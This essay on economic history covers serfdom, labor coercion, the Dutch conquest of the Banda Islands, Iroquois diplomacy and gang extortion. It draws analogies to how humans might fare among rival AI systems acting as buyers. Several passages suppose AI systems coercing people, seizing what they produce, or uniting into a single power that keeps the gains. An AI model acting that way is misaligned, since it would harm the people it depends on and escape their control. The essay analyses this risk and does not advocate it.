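Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working can't all exist together, though any two of them can.

Russian landowners disagreed about whether peasants should be free to move. The great magnates offered better terms and protection, so they usually won the bidding for peasants and favored free movement. Landowning soldiers kept losing peasants to them and wanted to end free movement. The magnates' power declined under Ivan the Terrible and in the civil wars that followed, and the peasants lost their most useful allies. Among AI buyers, too, those that kept losing the bidding would have the most to gain from a ban on sellers switching buyers.

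Denmark tied its rural population to their places of birth in 1733 to secure cheaper labor. *Monopsony Power and Wages* compares farmhands with other workers before and after the change and finds that it strongly reduced farmhands' pay.

But scarce labor doesn't always lead to serfdom. The Black Death made English workers much scarcer after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admits that the theory can't explain this without politics. English landowners who had lost the most peasants would have wanted free movement to attract new ones, and this probably kept landowners from uniting.

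*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can spend money on force, such as guards or friendly courts, to make refusal more painful. A worker whose outside option is worth *u* gets only *u* − *g* by refusing, where *g* measures the force. Force replaces some of the wages the employer would otherwise pay to motivate hard work, so employers use more of it when hard work is worth more to them.

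Scarcity of labor therefore has two opposite effects on coercion: it raises the value of the work, which leads employers to use more force, and it can raise workers' wages elsewhere, which leads them to use less. Suppose a farm laborer produces $50 worth of grain a day and could earn $30 in a town. A plague kills many workers, grain becomes more expensive, and the laborer's daily output is now worth $70. If town wages rise only to $38, the gap between the value of the work and the town wage grows from $20 to $32, and employers use more force. If town wages rise to $60, the gap shrinks to $10 and they use less.

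Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe after the Black Death but later spread in the east. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns for peasants to escape to, and its landowners could sell grain to the west at good prices. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite a study of a British labor law whose results fit their prediction that demand for labor encourages force. The law made it a crime for workers to break an employment contract until 1875, as INET's *Between Free and Forced Labor* explains.

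A very productive employer is normally good to work for, because it can afford to pay more. In this model, however, a more productive employer is worse for people it can coerce, because it gains more from their effort and so uses more force. A highly productive AI buyer might likewise be the best employer for people who are free to leave and the worst for people who aren't. The number of employers matters less than where people can go when they escape, because if every rival uses force, someone who gets away from one may only end up with another.

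### Nutmeg on the Banda Islands

In the early seventeenth century the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, produced most of the world's nutmeg. The islanders sold it to merchants from Makassar, the English and the Dutch East India Company. They had no king the company could make an exclusive deal with. Local leaders known as *orang kaya* controlled the trade, and Jalur Rempah's *The Spice Trade in Banda Neira, Maluku* describes how they worked together against foreign attempts to monopolize it.

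In 1616 representatives of the Banda Islands signed a treaty that required them to sell all their nutmeg to the Dutch East India Company. It specifically barred sales to the English, the French and Makassar, according to *Treaties, Trade and Violence*. The islanders kept selling to the company's rivals. In 1621 Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen led an invasion, and the Dutch killed, enslaved or deported most of the population.

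Competition had made conquest more profitable. Suppose the nutmeg crop is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer, and the growers would accept $20,000. A lone buyer that already pays $20,000 can save at most $20,000 by seizing the crop. A buyer that has to outbid a rival may be paying close to $100,000, so it can save almost five times as much. If holding the islands by force costs $50,000 a year, only the buyer with a rival gains from conquest, provided it can keep the rival out afterwards.

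The price of nutmeg may not have been the only motive, since years earlier Coen had seen islanders kill a Dutch admiral and more than two dozen other Dutchmen. But Histori Bersama reports that Coen believed the company could get its monopoly only by expelling and eliminating the islanders.

The company's lasting interest in nutmeg did not protect the islanders, because other people could grow it. After 1621 the company controlled the islands, expected to stay and wanted as much nutmeg as it could sell at a profit. An owner in that position is supposed to look after its subjects, but the company protected the nutmeg by replacing the islanders with enslaved people, colonists and managers, as Samurai Archives' *Banda Islands* recounts.

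### The Iroquois between Britain and France

The Iroquois, a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, did much better out of a rivalry between stronger powers. They had only about 12,000 people and 2,200 fighters, according to Common Dreams (2023), yet they stayed independent of both Britain and France for decades.

Besides furs, the Iroquois could offer their help or neutrality in war. According to the Canadian Museum of History, they promised at a peace conference in Montreal in 1701, after half a century of exhausting conflict, to stay out of future wars between the French and the English. They also had an alliance with Britain's northern colonies, the Covenant Chain, under which the colonies recognized Iroquois dominance over other Native nations across a huge area. When the Mohawks, one of the Iroquois nations, announced in the 1750s that they would end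 the alliance, the British responded quickly because a war with France was coming and they needed the Iroquois at least to stay neutral.

Native fighters still had bargaining power in the last weeks of French rule. In August 1760, more than 18,000 British troops were closing in on Montreal, where France's Native allies had nearly 800 warriors around the city. The British still asked those allies to stay out of the fighting, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)*.

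After France gave up its mainland territory in 1763, Native nations could no longer threaten to side with it. Britain still tried to protect Native land through a royal proclamation that year, though it did not recognize full Native sovereignty, according to EBSCO. The American Revolution then created a new pair of rivals. In 1776 representatives of four Iroquois nations went to Philadelphia to confirm their neutrality, and the Continental Congress tried to recruit them as soldiers.

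This second rivalry ended in the peace of 1783, when Britain accepted boundaries that abandoned the Native nations that had sided with it. Frederick Haldimand, the British governor of Quebec, wrote of being "heartily ashamed", as the Journal of the American Revolution's *Thunderstruck* (2024) reports. People who gain from a rivalry can lose those gains when one side leaves or when the two sides settle without them.

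The Iroquois probably fared better than the Banda islanders because what they offered was hard to take by force. An attack by either power would have pushed Iroquois fighters toward the other. The Dutch, by contrast, could seize the islanders' nutmeg trees and bring in other people to tend them. People dealing with rival AI systems would be in the Iroquois' position only if they could offer something an attacker would lose by attacking, such as willing cooperation that helped one system against another.

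### The case for a united buyer

A rivalry that raises workers' pay may still leave them worse off if it leads to war. In the town, a second employer raises workers' combined gain from $2,000 to $3,556 an hour. If conflict between the two employers destroyed 44% of the $3,556, workers would gain no more than they did with one employer. They would be worse off than with one employer if the fighting also destroyed the homes, farms and other jobs they depended on.

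Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, show how fighting between rulers can use up almost everything gained by suppressing banditry. In the simplest version of their model, which has no ruler, half the population become bandits. The rest farm but spend half their effort guarding their crops, so output is a quarter of what it could be. A single ruler can raise output by hiring guards to suppress banditry. Competing rulers also have to hire soldiers to fight each other, and as more rulers enter, output falls almost to the level without a ruler.

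But the single ruler keeps the gain. If it can take crops about as easily as bandits can, farmers are no better off than before. If it is better at taking them, farmers can end up worse off, with about 41% less in one example. Similarly, if a united AI system prevented wars, people would share the savings only if they could demand a share or the system's goals included giving them one.

A single taker can also be better for people when the alternative is several takers who each charge them. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips in Indonesia and saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. Officials along a road each set their own charge, and the study finds evidence that this pushes up the total. A high charge may discourage trips and leave less for the other officials, but each official has little reason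 to care about that loss. A single official in charge of the whole road would have a reason to charge less, because the loss would be their own. Rival AI systems could do similar harm if people had to deal with all of them instead of choosing one.

An agreement between El Salvador's two main gangs offers rare evidence of what people gain and lose when violent rivals stop fighting. The national homicide rate fell by nearly half after the gangs agreed in March 2016 to respect each other's territory. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) uses a distributor's records of more than 50,000 payments its drivers had made to gangs. Payments rose by 20–25% in areas where the gangs had previously competed, compared with areas that one gang already controlled. The retail price of medicines rose by 8%, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that require regular medication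 rose by 9%.

Brown and colleagues think the gangs had more time and people to spend on extortion once they stopped fighting. Drivers could never choose which gang to pay, so the earlier rivalry hadn't kept payments down by letting drivers switch gangs.

Most residents probably still gained from the pact. El Salvador had 103 murders per 100,000 people in 2015, so a fall of nearly half would mean roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 people each year, if the pact caused all of it. Trucks that were extorted paid an average of about $16 per route, so the increase came to $3 or $4. A police force able to stop both the killing and the extortion would have served residents better than either the pact or the fighting before it. Similarly, a government that could keep AI buyers from using force would let people sell to rivals without living through their wars.
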